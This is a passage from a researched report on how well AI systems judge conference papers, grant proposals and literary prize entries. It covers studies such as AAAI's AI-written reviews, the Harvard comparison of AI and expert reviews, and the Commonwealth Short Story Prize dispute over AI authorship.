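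Agreement across the whole field is also weak evidence that a model can pick out the very best entries, which matter most to a prize. Guo gave some of the models papers that had won awards at major conferences, leaving out any that a model recognised. GPT-6 Astra put the typical award winner at the 59th percentile and the typical ordinary submission at the 58th. Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly better, putting them at the 51st and 45th. Of the four models that Guo compared most closely, only Google's Gemini 4 Argon showed a large gap, putting them at the 77th and 58th.

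Many other studies test whether AI can predict past decisions. Konan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *PaperScorer*, trained a model on ICLR papers and their outcomes, then tested it on a set where half the papers had been successful. It was right 68% of the time, 2.7 percentage points better than the best general-purpose model they tried. They estimate from the NeurIPS experiments that even an ideal predictor would be right only about 80% of the time, because the decisions are partly random. Their model did best on papers with very high or very low human ratings, and all the models performed close to chance on those in the middle.

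This helps to explain why *ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) got a much better result. It combined several AI reviewers with different instructions and matched the ICLR 2025 decision on 81.8% of papers, against 83.9% for the average human reviewer. But the test included every paper that the conference had singled out for a talk or special mention, and only a tenth of the other accepted papers. The singled-out papers made up about two-thirds of the accepted papers in the test, compared with a sixth at the conference, so the test had unusually few difficult cases. The human figure is also flawed, because the reviewers' recommendations influenced the decisions they were supposed to predict.

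Models may also remember published decisions. Guo gave Claude Opus 5.5 the titles of 60 ICLR 2026 papers, and it named a first author for 27, all correctly. Konan and colleagues checked GPT-5.5 for the same problem and found no clear evidence that memory had helped it. Guo plans to compare the models' rankings with the ICLR 2027 decisions, due on 16 December 2026, which would avoid the problem.

### Consistency and correctness

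*56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports how Zongrui Yang's team at the University of Auckland measured how often a model's marks change from one run to the next. The team had each model review 200 ICLR papers ten times under identical conditions, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. The steadiest model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same mark all ten times for 56.5% of papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30%. Every model's marks stayed within one point for at least 91.5% of papers.

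Ten identical marks in a row is a strict test, since a model that gives its usual mark 19 times out of 20 would pass it for only about 60% of papers. Still, when marks are close together, a one-point change could move a paper past much of the field. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, asked an older model, GPT-4o mini, to rate 232 papers from their abstracts. It put 97% of them between 6 and 8 out of 10, and 87 papers shared the top mark. Averaging over several runs reduces this problem at little cost.

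A model can score consistently and still make the same errors every time. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) compares six AI reviewers on the same 150 papers. Two reviews by the same system differed by less than a point on average, but the systems' average ratings ranged from 3.95 to 8.43. The strictest gave at least a weak accept to 7% of the papers and the most generous to 99%, so they can't all be right about how many papers deserve acceptance.

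A model can grade consistently because it barely distinguishes between submissions. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a test of AI agents on open research problems, GPT-6 Astra graded each submission four times and gave 86.5% of them the same overall grade every time, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra was more consistent partly because it passed no submissions through the first two stages of grading. In Guo's main sample, it gave 23 of 24 papers the same mark.

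Asking an AI for a ranking can provide information that its marks don't. On older ICLR papers, Guo checked how often GPT-6 Astra put an accepted paper above a rejected one. Its marks did so 51% of the time, no better than chance, while its percentile estimates did so 72% of the time.

Switching to a newer version of a model changes the marks more than rerunning the same version does. On 183 randomly chosen ICLR 2027 papers, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, would have accepted 62%, while Opus 5.5, released in September, would have accepted 10%. When Guo told both versions that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions, the gap on a smaller sample was still 79 percentage points. The two versions' rankings were much more alike, with a correlation of 0.73, but when each picked its top 30% from 56 papers, they agreed on only about 12 of 17. An organiser who switches models halfway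 through a round would treat early and late entrants differently, and a cutoff set with last year's model may be useless with this year's.

### What funders have tried

Stanford Impact Labs, which funds research on social problems, tested an AI ranking system on four years of its own applications. It receives over 70 short proposals a year, and generalist reviewers choose about 15 for experts to examine. Several AI agents first wrote background analyses of each proposal, including a literature review. Another agent compared proposals two at a time, in over a thousand match-ups, and the lab used a method from chess to turn the results into a ranking. Across more than 200 applications, the system matched the generalists at identifying the proposals the lab eventually funded, according to the lab's *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding*. Ranking a full pool took two days and cost about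 $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual process.

The article does not give the number of funded proposals either side identified, so "on par" could mean that both did well or that both did poorly. The comparison also favours the generalists, because a proposal they left off the shortlist had little chance of funding. If the AI ranked such a proposal highly, that counted as a mistake even if the proposal was excellent. The AI may also have had an advantage, because a literature search might have turned up announcements of projects that had already won money, unless the lab prevented this. The lab plans to publish a full report and says that people will continue to review every proposal.

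The UKRI-funded project that is testing triage on past applications also covers AI as a reviewer and as a meta-reviewer, which combines other people's reviews, according to UKRI's *Data for Metascience Successful Projects* (2025). The Open University adds a fourth role, in which specialist agents each score one criterion, such as originality, and gives October 2026 as the target for a blueprint that funders could adopt. The University of Sheffield's *Can Large Language Models support research grant peer review?* page lists only one paper from the project so far, the study of 2,267 proposals. The team also plans to simulate the effect of adding AI marks to funders' usual process, but it has not reported results for that or for the meta-reviewer.

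The published correlations allow a rough estimate of how well an AI system could serve as a third reviewer, judged against the average opinion of a very large group of reviewers. The average of two human marks would correlate with that opinion at about 0.62. Adding the AI mark would raise this to 0.66, and adding a third human mark instead would raise it to 0.70. An AI system as weak as Gemma would thus provide a little over half the benefit of a third human reviewer. A funder would first have to put the marks on a common scale, because the model gives most proposals nearly the same mark and would otherwise have little influence. The estimate also doesn't account for a single model's biases affecting every proposal, whereas a reviewer's odd tastes affect only a few.

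### Whether agreement is the right standard

All these tests treat human marks or decisions as the correct answer. This is arguably circular, because if the experts are often wrong, a system that copies them will be wrong too, and a better judge would get a low score for disagreeing.

How serious this is depends on what the organiser has promised. If a prize promises its judges' choice, the system needs to agree with those judges, and measuring that agreement is not circular. A funder, however, wants research that turns out well, and expert opinion is only an indirect guide to that. Thelwall and colleagues accept that there is no gold standard for proposals. For example, they say reviewers tend to be harsher about subjects they know well, so a proposal gains an advantage if none of its reviewers is a specialist in its subject.

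The objection does show that low agreement is weak evidence against a model. Even a perfect predictor of UK reviewers' average mark would have a correlation of only about 0.70 with the average of three of them. High agreement doesn't prove good judgement, since people and models may both prefer polished writing or fashionable topics. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the changes that ICLR reviewers made to their marks in 2025, assuming that nobody had learned anything new about the papers. The correlation between reviewers rose from 0.15 to 0.26, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Real reviewers do sometimes learn from an author's reply, so the actual effect may have been better.

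Another way to test AI marks is to compare them, alongside expert marks, with how the work turns out. Huang and Zhou compared human and AI marks for ICLR papers with later citations. Human marks predicted citations better than any of the five AI methods, although one method added predictive information that the human marks had missed. That method, which had the model score five papers together, was also the only one that could rank papers within the accepted group. This is limited evidence against AI judging, because the experiment used GPT-4o mini and showed it only abstracts or summaries. Using citations also favours human marks, because they help decide which papers are accepted, and acceptance at a major conference brings a paper more readers.

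Grants are harder to study this way because a rejected project usually has no outcome to measure. Thelwall and colleagues add that outcomes can be an unfair measure even of funded projects, since researchers may have to abandon a sensible vaccine idea because of unexpected side effects. They cite work at Fermilab, an American physics laboratory, in which older machine learning methods predicted several measures of a project's success, but the researchers did not compare the predictions with expert marks.

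A funder can get a quicker answer by asking new experts to assess the proposals on which people and the AI disagreed, without telling them who preferred which. Stanford Impact Labs suggests its system may have identified good proposals that its reviewers missed, and this comparison could test that.

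## AI-written reviews compared with human reviews

Most reviewers give a mark and write a report. Authors can use the report to improve their work, and decision-makers can weigh the reasons in it. In the two most important studies of AI-written reports so far, readers preferred them to human ones on most criteria. Neither study tested whether the reports lead to better decisions.

### How AAAI produced 22,977 reviews in a day

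For its 2026 conference, AAAI gave an AI review to all 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review. No major conference had done this before. Biswas and colleagues, who ran the pilot, had found that simply asking a language model for a review gives poor results, so they split the work into stages.

The system made a text copy of each paper and gave the model both the copy and the original PDF. The model then looked for five kinds of problem, one after another:

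- story: how the paper sets out its research problem
- presentation: how clearly it is written
- evaluations: whether the experiments are sufficient
- correctness: whether the mathematics and algorithms are right
- significance: how the work compares with earlier research

In the evaluations and correctness stages, the model could run short programs to test the paper's mathematics and code. In the significance stage, it could search the web for published work. At each stage it also had the findings from the earlier ones.

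The model then combined its findings into a draft, checked the draft for unsupported claims and conflicts with the paper, and corrected it. A further automatic check looked for problems such as a revealed author's name, and a person inspected the serious cases. The team first ran the five stages on 30% of the papers and looked through the results before continuing. The run took less than 24 hours and cost less than $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered by donating credits.

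Each labelled review listed strengths and weaknesses but gave no score or recommendation, and it replaced none of the human reviews. Senior committee members could use it when deciding which papers to promote to the second phase, and authors whose papers advanced could reply to it.

### What authors and reviewers thought

The organisers asked authors and committee members to rate individual human and AI reviews. They received 5,834 responses, 2,009 of them about AI reviews. Respondents rated their agreement with a series of statements on a scale from −2 to 2.

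Respondents rated AI reviews higher than human reviews on six of the nine criteria. The largest differences were for identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61) and suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54). Respondents rated human reviews higher on the other three, judging AI reviews more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), contain technical errors (0.22) and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

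Overall, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Committee members saw them as an addition to human reviews, not a substitute. Of those who responded, 46.6% said the AI review had found concerns that a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% said it had missed points that a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

The survey was voluntary, and authors sent in only 575 responses about AI reviews, at most one for every 40 papers. People with strong feelings were probably more likely to respond. This could have biased the results in either direction, since an AI conference attracts enthusiasts but a bad review makes people want to complain. Respondents also knew which reviews were AI-written.

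Authors had another reason to prefer the AI reviews: only the human reviews came with a score that could lead to rejection. Authors did favour the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. But resentment of the scores can't be the whole explanation, because authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough.

### Finding planted errors

The team also tested whether the system could find planted errors, a measure that did not depend on anyone's opinion of the reviews. A language model inserted errors into papers from the previous year's conference, producing 783 altered papers with one error each. The full system then reviewed every altered paper, and the team compared its reviews with those from a single prompt. Another model judged whether each review had identified the planted error.

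| Kind of error | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

Splitting the work into stages let the system find about 50% more errors, so an organiser who pastes papers into a chatbot should not expect results like AAAI's. But no human reviewers took the same test, so nobody knows whether 64% is better than a person would do. The test also did not count false alarms, so a system that flagged everything would have scored well. Errors invented by a language model may also be easier for another language model to spot than the errors researchers make.

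### AI against well-paid experts

AAAI had to recruit thousands of extra reviewers in a hurry, so its human reviews may have been easy to beat. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) set a higher standard by using reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on academics' drafts before journal submission. Specialists in the field choose the reviewers, who must read the whole paper and write at least one and a half to two pages. The reviewers know that good work may bring another paid assignment. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality.

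The experiment covered 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews from 2019 to 2026. Ten manuscripts had two reviews each. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, reviewed every manuscript under two conditions. In the matched condition, it had the same guidelines as the human reviewers and no outside tools. In the tuned condition, it had a specially written prompt and could search the web, which it did an average of 12.4 times per review.

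GPT-5.5, from the rival company OpenAI, then judged the reviews without being told who had written them. It compared each pair twice, once in each order, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. This meant a review could not win just because the judge favoured whichever text came first.

The AI review won 132 of the 134 overall comparisons in the tuned condition, and the other two had no consistent winner. It won all 134 in the matched condition, according to the Chinese outlet 字母榜's *陶哲轩尴尬了，哈佛研究显示AI审稿比专家强* (2026). When King and Worthington later gave the judge the manuscripts as well as the reviews, the AI review still won at least 132 pairs, according to Dolan's *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (2026).

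The AI reviews' lead varied by topic. Another Chinese outlet, 新智元, gives the average marks out of 10 in *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026). Overall, the tuned AI reviews received 8.7 and the human ones 6.0. The gap was widest for advice on sources, at 9.55 to 4.73, and on figures and tables, at 7.57 to 2.95. Many human reviewers had not mentioned the figures. The lead on sources came largely from web search. Without it, the AI review won only 62% of comparisons on that topic.

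Three former editors of leading journals also compared ten randomly chosen pairs each, and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 cases. 新智元 emphasizes that the editors agreed with GPT-5.5 more often (87%) than with each other (80%). But a judge that always picked the AI review would also have agreed with them 87% of the time, because that is how often they chose it. The editors' choices still matter because they show that human experts, not only AI systems, can prefer AI reviews. However, the comparisons cover only ten papers, and the editors had not read the manuscripts, so they could not tell whether a confident criticism was correct.

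### Errors in the reviews

King and Worthington therefore checked the matched AI reviews and the human reviews against the manuscripts. They split each review into separate claims and had a model look for evidence in the manuscript that contradicted each claim. A claim counted as wrong only if the manuscript contradicted it, for example if a reviewer said a robustness test was missing when it was in section 5.

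Claims in human reviews were judged wrong in 152 of 956 assessments (15.9%), compared with 57 of 1,039 (5.5%) for claims in AI reviews. Around 64% of the human reviews contained at least one such error, compared with 37% of the AI reviews.

The checking seems reliable. People checked 90 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 87. In the other three, the model had wrongly marked a claim by the AI as false. King and Worthington also planted 258 false statements in the reviews, and the model caught all of them. In a separate check on the tuned reviews, they looked up 651 references, and all of them existed.

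These results contradict the view of AAAI's respondents that AI reviews were more error-prone than human ones. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than the model AAAI used in autumn 2025, which may account for some of the difference. The two studies also measured errors differently. AAAI's respondents gave their impression of a whole review, and an author may count a pointless suggestion as a mistake. King and Worthington counted only statements that the manuscript disproves, so misjudging how much a flaw matters did not count as an error.

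### Whether the judge just prefers AI prose

Language models tend to prefer text written by other language models, so GPT-5.5 might have favored the AI reviews for their style. To test this, King and Worthington had Claude rewrite all 134 human reviews in its own style without changing their arguments. The rewritten reviews still lost every comparison, and their average mark fell slightly, from 5.93 to 5.87.

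Length does not explain the result either, since the AI review won in all 44 pairs where the two reviews were about equally long. Claude also does not seem to have benefited from having seen the published versions of older papers in its training data. Without web access, its reviews averaged 8.2 for manuscripts from 2022 or earlier and 8.1 for those from 2025 and 2026. When Claude and GPT swapped roles as reviewer and judge, AI reviews still won more than 90% of comparisons.

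Together, these checks make it very unlikely that surface style decided the result, but the two models may still share a standard for what a good review contains. If both favor broad coverage, the judge will score the review that comments on everything higher, even after the rewriting. The criteria also reward broad coverage. A human expert who spends two pages on the one flaw that ruins a paper gets a low mark for figures and tables, although an editor might find that review more useful.

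*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects several other objections. Critics say that a language model produced the criteria, that nobody compared them with criteria written by people, that the sample contains little qualitative research, and that the former editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects. Erz also finds a win rate of almost 100% suspicious. But a win rate measures how consistent an advantage is, not how large, so a reviewer who is always somewhat more thorough will win nearly every time. Erz still believes language models are excellent at reviewing papers, and runs drafts through one before showing them to colleagues.

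King and Worthington did not measure whether authors' revisions improved their papers, study acceptance decisions, or examine what would happen to research if AI did most of the reviewing. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that they want more evidence before extending the result beyond rapidPeer and the social sciences. They disclosed a conflict of interest because they helped create and run rapidPeer, but the service sells human reviews, which the result does not favor.

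### Why other studies disagree

King and Worthington summarise two 2026 comparisons from medical journals that reached opposite conclusions. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts by humans and by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, without being told which were which. They rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

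The difference in measures probably explains much of this. The *BMJ Open* study looked at what the reviews discussed and, according to *Just Ask the Model*, found that the AI reviews covered a narrower range of themes and paid less attention to interpretation and originality. The cardiology editors rated the quality of the reviews. A model could easily write good reviews that all raise the same kinds of point, which would score badly on the first measure and well on the second.

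Variety also depends on the number of reviewers. A journal usually asks two or more people with different backgrounds and interests, and one run of one model can't match that variety. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026), a study of 20 computer architecture submissions, found that adding AI reviewers increased the share of human comments that at least one AI reviewer also made. The share was still rising at ten AI reviewers, the most the study tried. Its best model, Claude Opus 4.7, matched 85% of the human comments on average. About a third of the AI comments matched no human comment. Some of these were presumably wrong or trivial, but others may have been good points the human reviewers missed.

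In *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, a survey of the field, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note that simple prompts have tended to produce generic and overly positive reviews. Developers have responded by training models on expert reviews, dividing the work among several AI agents, and having the system check and revise its own comments.

This may explain a finding that the editors of *Organization Science* reported in April 2026, according to 字母榜. They analysed more than 10,000 reviews and found that those written with heavy use of AI were harder to read and covered fewer issues. The reviewers had used whatever tool and prompt they liked, perhaps to save time. The finding is therefore about reviewers quietly handing their work to AI, rather than about a system that an organiser has designed and tested.

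Better models seem to need less of this help. AAAI's single prompt found only 43% of the planted errors in its test, but in the matched condition of the Harvard experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 won every comparison when given only the human guidelines. The two tests are too different to compare directly. Still, a study of an older model with a basic prompt is weak evidence of what a careful organiser could achieve at the end of 2026.

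The AI's lead shrinks when it is compared with a paper's best human reviewer instead of a typical one. Carnegie Mellon University has built an AI reviewer and a benchmark on which expert scientists rated each criticism. On whole reviews, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best human reviewer in 48.6% of cases. That is a strong result against such a high standard, though the best human still did better in more than half of cases.

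The same project offers a remedy for nitpicking. Its system raises an average of 4.7 points per paper, and 95.5% of them count as sound on the benchmark, compared with 57.6% for a rival system that raises 18.6 points per paper. Organisers could therefore ask for a few well-supported criticisms instead of an exhaustive list.

### AI feedback for human reviewers

An AI system can also help people write better reviews. The conference ICLR tried this in 2025, in a randomised trial that Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe in *A large-scale randomized study of large language model feedback in peer review* (2026). Their system gave feedback on more than 20,000 randomly selected reviews, pointing out vague comments, apparent misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers were free to ignore the feedback.

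Of the reviewers who received AI feedback, 27% revised their reviews, adding about 80 words on average. Assessors who did not know which version was which usually found the revised one more informative. Authors and reviewers also had longer discussions when the AI had given feedback.

The evidence on discussions is more reliable because it compares randomly assigned groups, whereas the reviewers who revised their reports chose to do so and may have been the more conscientious ones. Still, using AI to advise reviewers carries little risk, since a person has read the paper and remains responsible for the whole review. But nearly three-quarters of the reviewers changed nothing, and careless reviewers are probably the least likely to act on advice.

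### Better reports and better decisions

A review can help an author a lot without helping anyone choose between papers. rapidPeer tells its reviewers not to concentrate on whether a paper is good enough for a particular journal, so the Harvard experiment compared advice on revision. In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) accepts that AI may now do the work of helping authors, but thinks an accountable person should decide what a field ought to read.

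Turner also retells a story from the psychologist Paul Bloom, who edits the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. Bloom gave Claude a paper he had already submitted to a leading journal. Claude recommended rejection and asked for two more studies, and Bloom wished he had consulted it before submitting. Such advice is most useful while there is still time to act on it. A grant panel or prize jury, however, has to choose between the entries as they stand, and a list of possible improvements to each may not show which is best.

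A more thorough review can even make it harder to choose between papers. Respondents to the AAAI survey complained that the AI reviews were too long and did not separate serious problems from small ones. An area chair who receives twenty criticisms of every paper still has to work out which ones should count against it, and a strong paper may receive about as many as a weak one.

The AAAI pilot can't show whether AI reviews improved the conference's decisions, because every paper received one and there was no comparison group. The share of committee respondents who changed their view of a paper, 13.8%, is not negligible, since several people assess each paper and some papers are close to the cutoff. But nobody knows whether those changes were for the better. An organiser could find out by giving AI reviews to a random half of the papers and having a second committee, working without AI, assess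 a sample from both halves. If the AI reviews help, the two committees should agree more often on the papers that had them.

### Novelty and significance

The most common complaint in the AAAI survey's written comments was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and likely impact poorly. The full system also did worse on significance when tested with planted errors, finding only 45% of those in significance compared with 76% of those in correctness. Its dedicated significance stage, which could search the web, had found 53%, so the model left out some of these errors when it combined its findings into a final review.

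Part of the difficulty is a lack of information. To judge whether an idea is new, a reviewer has to know what others have done, and the paper itself is a biased guide to that. Wu and colleagues describe systems that retrieve related papers and compare them with each of a paper's claimed contributions. The gain from web search in the Harvard experiment suggests that retrieval works for finding missing references. But even if a search shows that nobody has published an idea before, it can't settle whether the idea is important, because that depends partly on what other researchers will do with it.

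Most of the evidence for this weakness comes from models that are now out of date, and the 2026 evidence is mixed. In the Harvard experiment, the AI review won 92% of comparisons on theory and ideas and 100% on methods. This shows that a strong 2026 model can write comments on a paper's ideas that GPT-5.5 prefers to an expert's. But the experiment did not compare the reviews with any independent measure of importance, so it does not show that the model can tell an important idea from a minor one.

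Guo's test with award-winning conference papers comes closer to that question. Only one of four leading models ranked the winners well above ordinary submissions, so the weakness persists in some of the best current models but no longer seems common to all of them.

Human reviewers may not be much better than AI. No human took AAAI's planted-error test or Guo's award test, and the NeurIPS experiments showed that two committees often disagree about the same papers. An organiser who reserves judgements of originality for people is assuming that people judge it better than AI does, which these studies have not measured.

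## Judging stories, novels and poems

When a jury picks the winner of a literary prize, it is mostly expressing its own taste. A reviewer can find a mistake in a proof, and a funder can check years later whether a project produced anything useful. But no mistake in a short story would settle its merit, and the story's later reputation depends partly on which prizes it won.

When readers disagree about how good a story is, they can't look up who is right. In 2026, for example, the judges of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize praised the "lyrical precision" of "The Serpent in the Grove", by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, and made it the Caribbean winner. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) quotes two other Caribbean writers who thought much less of it. Kevin Jared Hosein, who won the same regional prize in 2015, said that none of its metaphors served the characters or the narrative.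 Marlon James, a Booker Prize winner, was amazed that a story could win with the line "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink".

Organisers can test an AI judge of fiction only by comparing its judgments with those of other readers, and they have to decide which readers. A model that predicts what most people enjoy might suit a web-fiction site but be useless to a jury that wants to reward something unfamiliar.

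### How far models and readers agree

In *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Chakrabarty and colleagues adapted a psychological test of creativity to fiction. Judges using their Torrance Test of Creative Writing answer pass-or-fail questions about fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration instead of giving one overall verdict. *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) lists some of the questions, such as whether the ending feels "natural and earned" and whether the story avoids clichés. Ten experts applied the test to 48 stories, some from the *New Yorker* and some by language models, and gave more than 2,000 verdicts. The human stories passed three to ten times as often, according to *Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models* (2024).

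ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 then judged stories with the same tests. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports that their verdicts had almost no correlation with the experts'. The experts agreed only moderately with each other, with a kappa of 0.41 overall (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement) and between 0.27 and 0.66 on individual tests. That limits how well any judge could have done, but it doesn't explain a result near zero, because the experts' verdicts had something in common that the models' verdicts lacked. All three models are now very old.

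The 2024 study of psychological depth got a much better result. People, including non-experts, rated how stories of about 450 words affected them, for example how much empathy they felt. The survey gives an average correlation of 0.51 between the models' marks and people's, rising to 0.68 for empathy. Perhaps models can predict an ordinary reader's reaction to a very short story more easily than an expert's opinion of how well a longer one is made.

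Results from 2026 still point in both directions. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), an AI judge agreed with people 89.9% of the time, and people agreed with each other 91.6% of the time. The AI did slightly worse than a person on quality and slightly better on genre, tone and style. These figures are less impressive than they look because the AI had the easier task of matching the combined human judgement. They also include agreement by chance. Two judges who each approved 95% of stories at random would agree about 90% of the time.

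*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found much less agreement on stories written by people. It used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs that two judges put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Only elaboration, one of 11 qualities, scored above 0.30, the score two judges get when they order about 65% of pairs the same way. That result was respectable, because Kendall's figures run lower than the correlations usually reported for papers and grants, and 0.30 would be roughly 0.45 on that scale. But surprise scored 0.01, no better than tossing a coin, which is a serious weakness in a judge who has to pick one story from hundreds of competent ones.

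A fixed pass mark makes matters worse. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) counted a plot as creative if the model gave it at least 4 for both logic and originality. The model passed only 3 of 150 creative plots and none of the 150 uncreative ones, so as a screen it would have rejected 98% of the creative plots. As with research papers, ranking is safer, though its quality still depends on how well the model judges the writing.

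Some researchers have trusted the marks anyway. *LLM Review* (2026) tests ways for AI systems to improve their stories by commenting on each other's drafts. It used GPT-4o to mark science fiction from 0 to 5 on qualities such as character depth and world-building, and justified this by citing earlier evidence that models can match human evaluators, even on creative work. If GPT-4o's standards differ from readers', a writing system developed this way will improve by the wrong standards.

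Prize organisers would also need to know whether their AI judge favours machine-written prose. *CLIN* (2026) has a suitable design for testing this. It uses 200 short Persian texts on themes such as hope and longing, half by people and half by GPT-3.5, and five people rated every one. If a model rates the machine-written half higher, relative to the human-written half, than people do, it has a bias. An organiser could repeat this with old longlisted stories and new machine-written ones on the same subjects. Organisers of novel or poetry prizes have more reason to run their own test, because these experiments mostly used short stories or plots.

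### Human judges and machine-written stories

The best-known disputes about AI at literary prizes have been about who wrote the entries rather than who judged them. Some prizes openly accept AI-assisted writing. Japan's Hoshi Shinichi award received 2,107 entries for its 2026 round and counted 491 as partly AI-created, according to Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature*. Three of the four winners in the general division had used AI. One apparently used it only to name a fictional disease, while another extensively rewrote material from ChatGPT.

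In *Creative Writing and AI*, Park (2026) describes serving as head judge of a 2024 story contest at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Students could enter work by a person, a machine or both, and had to document their process in a separate file. Three literary scholars read all 41 stories without seeing those files, so they didn't know how each story was made. They took notes independently and then added up their scores. Of the entries, 16 were by people alone, 4 by AI alone and 21 by people and AI together.

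All four stories written entirely by AI ranked in the middle. The winning author had drafted their story in a mixture of Chinese and English, then used Claude to translate it and expand some of the descriptions. A student had spent 15 to 30 hours writing another entry, a strange piece about sea creatures, without any AI, but all three judges had been certain that it relied heavily on AI.

Park concludes that telling human from machine writing is "virtually impossible". The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, because Park describes examples the judges got wrong but not how often they guessed correctly. Also, most entrants were beginners, and many of the human stories were as formulaic as the machine ones. AI's respectable ranking is more informative. Park attributes it to judging criteria that reward tidy organisation, description and realistic dialogue, which AI produces easily.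 A prize that gives its first readers a checklist of such qualities may be advancing competent, conventional stories, whether people or AI wrote them.

The result of another blind test is less impressive than it sounds. In 2023, a Chinese science fiction competition awarded second prize to a story that Shen Yang had generated with AI over 66 rounds of prompting. The organiser had invited the entry and kept the experiment secret from the judges. But Yu notes that 18 stories shared second prize and that about 90 of the roughly 200 entries won something.

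### The Commonwealth case

Human readers had narrowed the 7,806 entries to five regional winners (The Free Press, 2026). The British literary magazine Granta published their stories online in May. On 18 May Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor who studies AI and innovation, wrote on Bluesky that the Caribbean prize had gone to a story that looked 100% AI-generated.

Critics first based their case on style. They pointed to the dashes in Nazir's story, about 28 in 3,385 words, and to its frequent statements of what a thing is not before what it is. Results from Pangram, an AI detector that estimates whether a language model wrote a text, later added to the case. According to Scroll.in, a research scientist at the company said that three of the five winning stories seemed partly or wholly AI-written, and that no winner from before 2025 did.

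Nazir denied it, arguing that detectors wrongly flag highly polished human prose. He told the *Observer* that chronic health conditions keep him from typing for long, so he dictates his work and makes few changes at the keyboard.

The Foundation's director-general explained its position in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (Farook, 2026). The prize takes only unpublished fiction, and submitting unpublished work to an AI detector would raise problems of consent and ownership. Without a reliable tool that avoided those problems, the prize had to operate on "the principle of trust". All the shortlisted writers had stated that they had not used AI.

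The Foundation then spent a month questioning all five regional winners about how they worked and examining drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. On 22 June it announced that it was satisfied that AI had not written the stories (Farook, 2026, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*). It still declined to use detectors, again citing concerns about unpublished work, although by then the winning stories were on Granta's website and outsiders had scanned them. On 30 June it named Nazir the overall winner (Scroll.in, 2026, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*). Louise Doughty, who chaired the judges, called the story "original, poetic and deeply moving" (Commonwealth Foundation, *Revisit the 2026 prize*).

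Granta had published the winners since the prize began in 2012. Its trust board decided to stop, and to end all publishing partnerships with outside organisations, for the sake of the magazine's "own editorial integrity".

The dispute was about authorship, and critics complained that the human judges had chosen badly. The closest anyone came to alleging that AI did the judging was when Pangram labelled one judge's published praise for Nazir's story "AI-assisted". Even if that label was correct, it would show only that the judge used AI to help write the praise, not that AI chose the story.

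At least seven people read each winning story, and if the critics are right, all those who read Nazir's failed to notice that a machine had written it. Many experienced readers were confident that a machine wrote it, and they were wrong if the Foundation is right that the work is his own. O'Sullivan (2026) argues in *AI can write prize-winning fiction. Now what?* that reading is no longer enough to establish authorship, which seems correct on either account of the Commonwealth case. The judges may still be good at judging fiction, which is a different skill from identifying who or what wrote it.

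Some critics thought the judging itself was at fault. Lina Abushouk, quoted in Global Voices, argues that prizes have rewarded one kind of postcolonial story so consistently that a language model can reproduce it convincingly. Kejera (2026) tested this charge in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* by rereading every winner since 2012. Kejera, who was shortlisted in 2020 and so had a personal interest in the answer, found that the stories shared habits but varied far too much to be called formulaic.

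Kejera found that most of the stories get to the point within two paragraphs, and attributes this to first readers' workload. These readers, often volunteers, have to read hundreds of stories quickly, so they favour those they can grasp quickly. A language model doesn't have this time pressure and can read the last page of every story as easily as the first. This is a reasonable argument for giving it some of the first reading, but only if it judges stories well enough.

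### Asking Claude for a verdict

Granta had published the winners but had no part in choosing them. To look into the accusation, the magazine showed Nazir's story to Claude and asked whether it was AI-generated, according to a statement by its publisher, Sigrid Rausing (2026). Claude answered that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", but added that a few passages had the odd, specific detail that models struggle to produce, which might point to a human core. Rausing described AI as the most efficient tool available for detecting AI writing beyond "human hunches", but allowed that its verdicts on Commonwealth writers might reflect its own bias.

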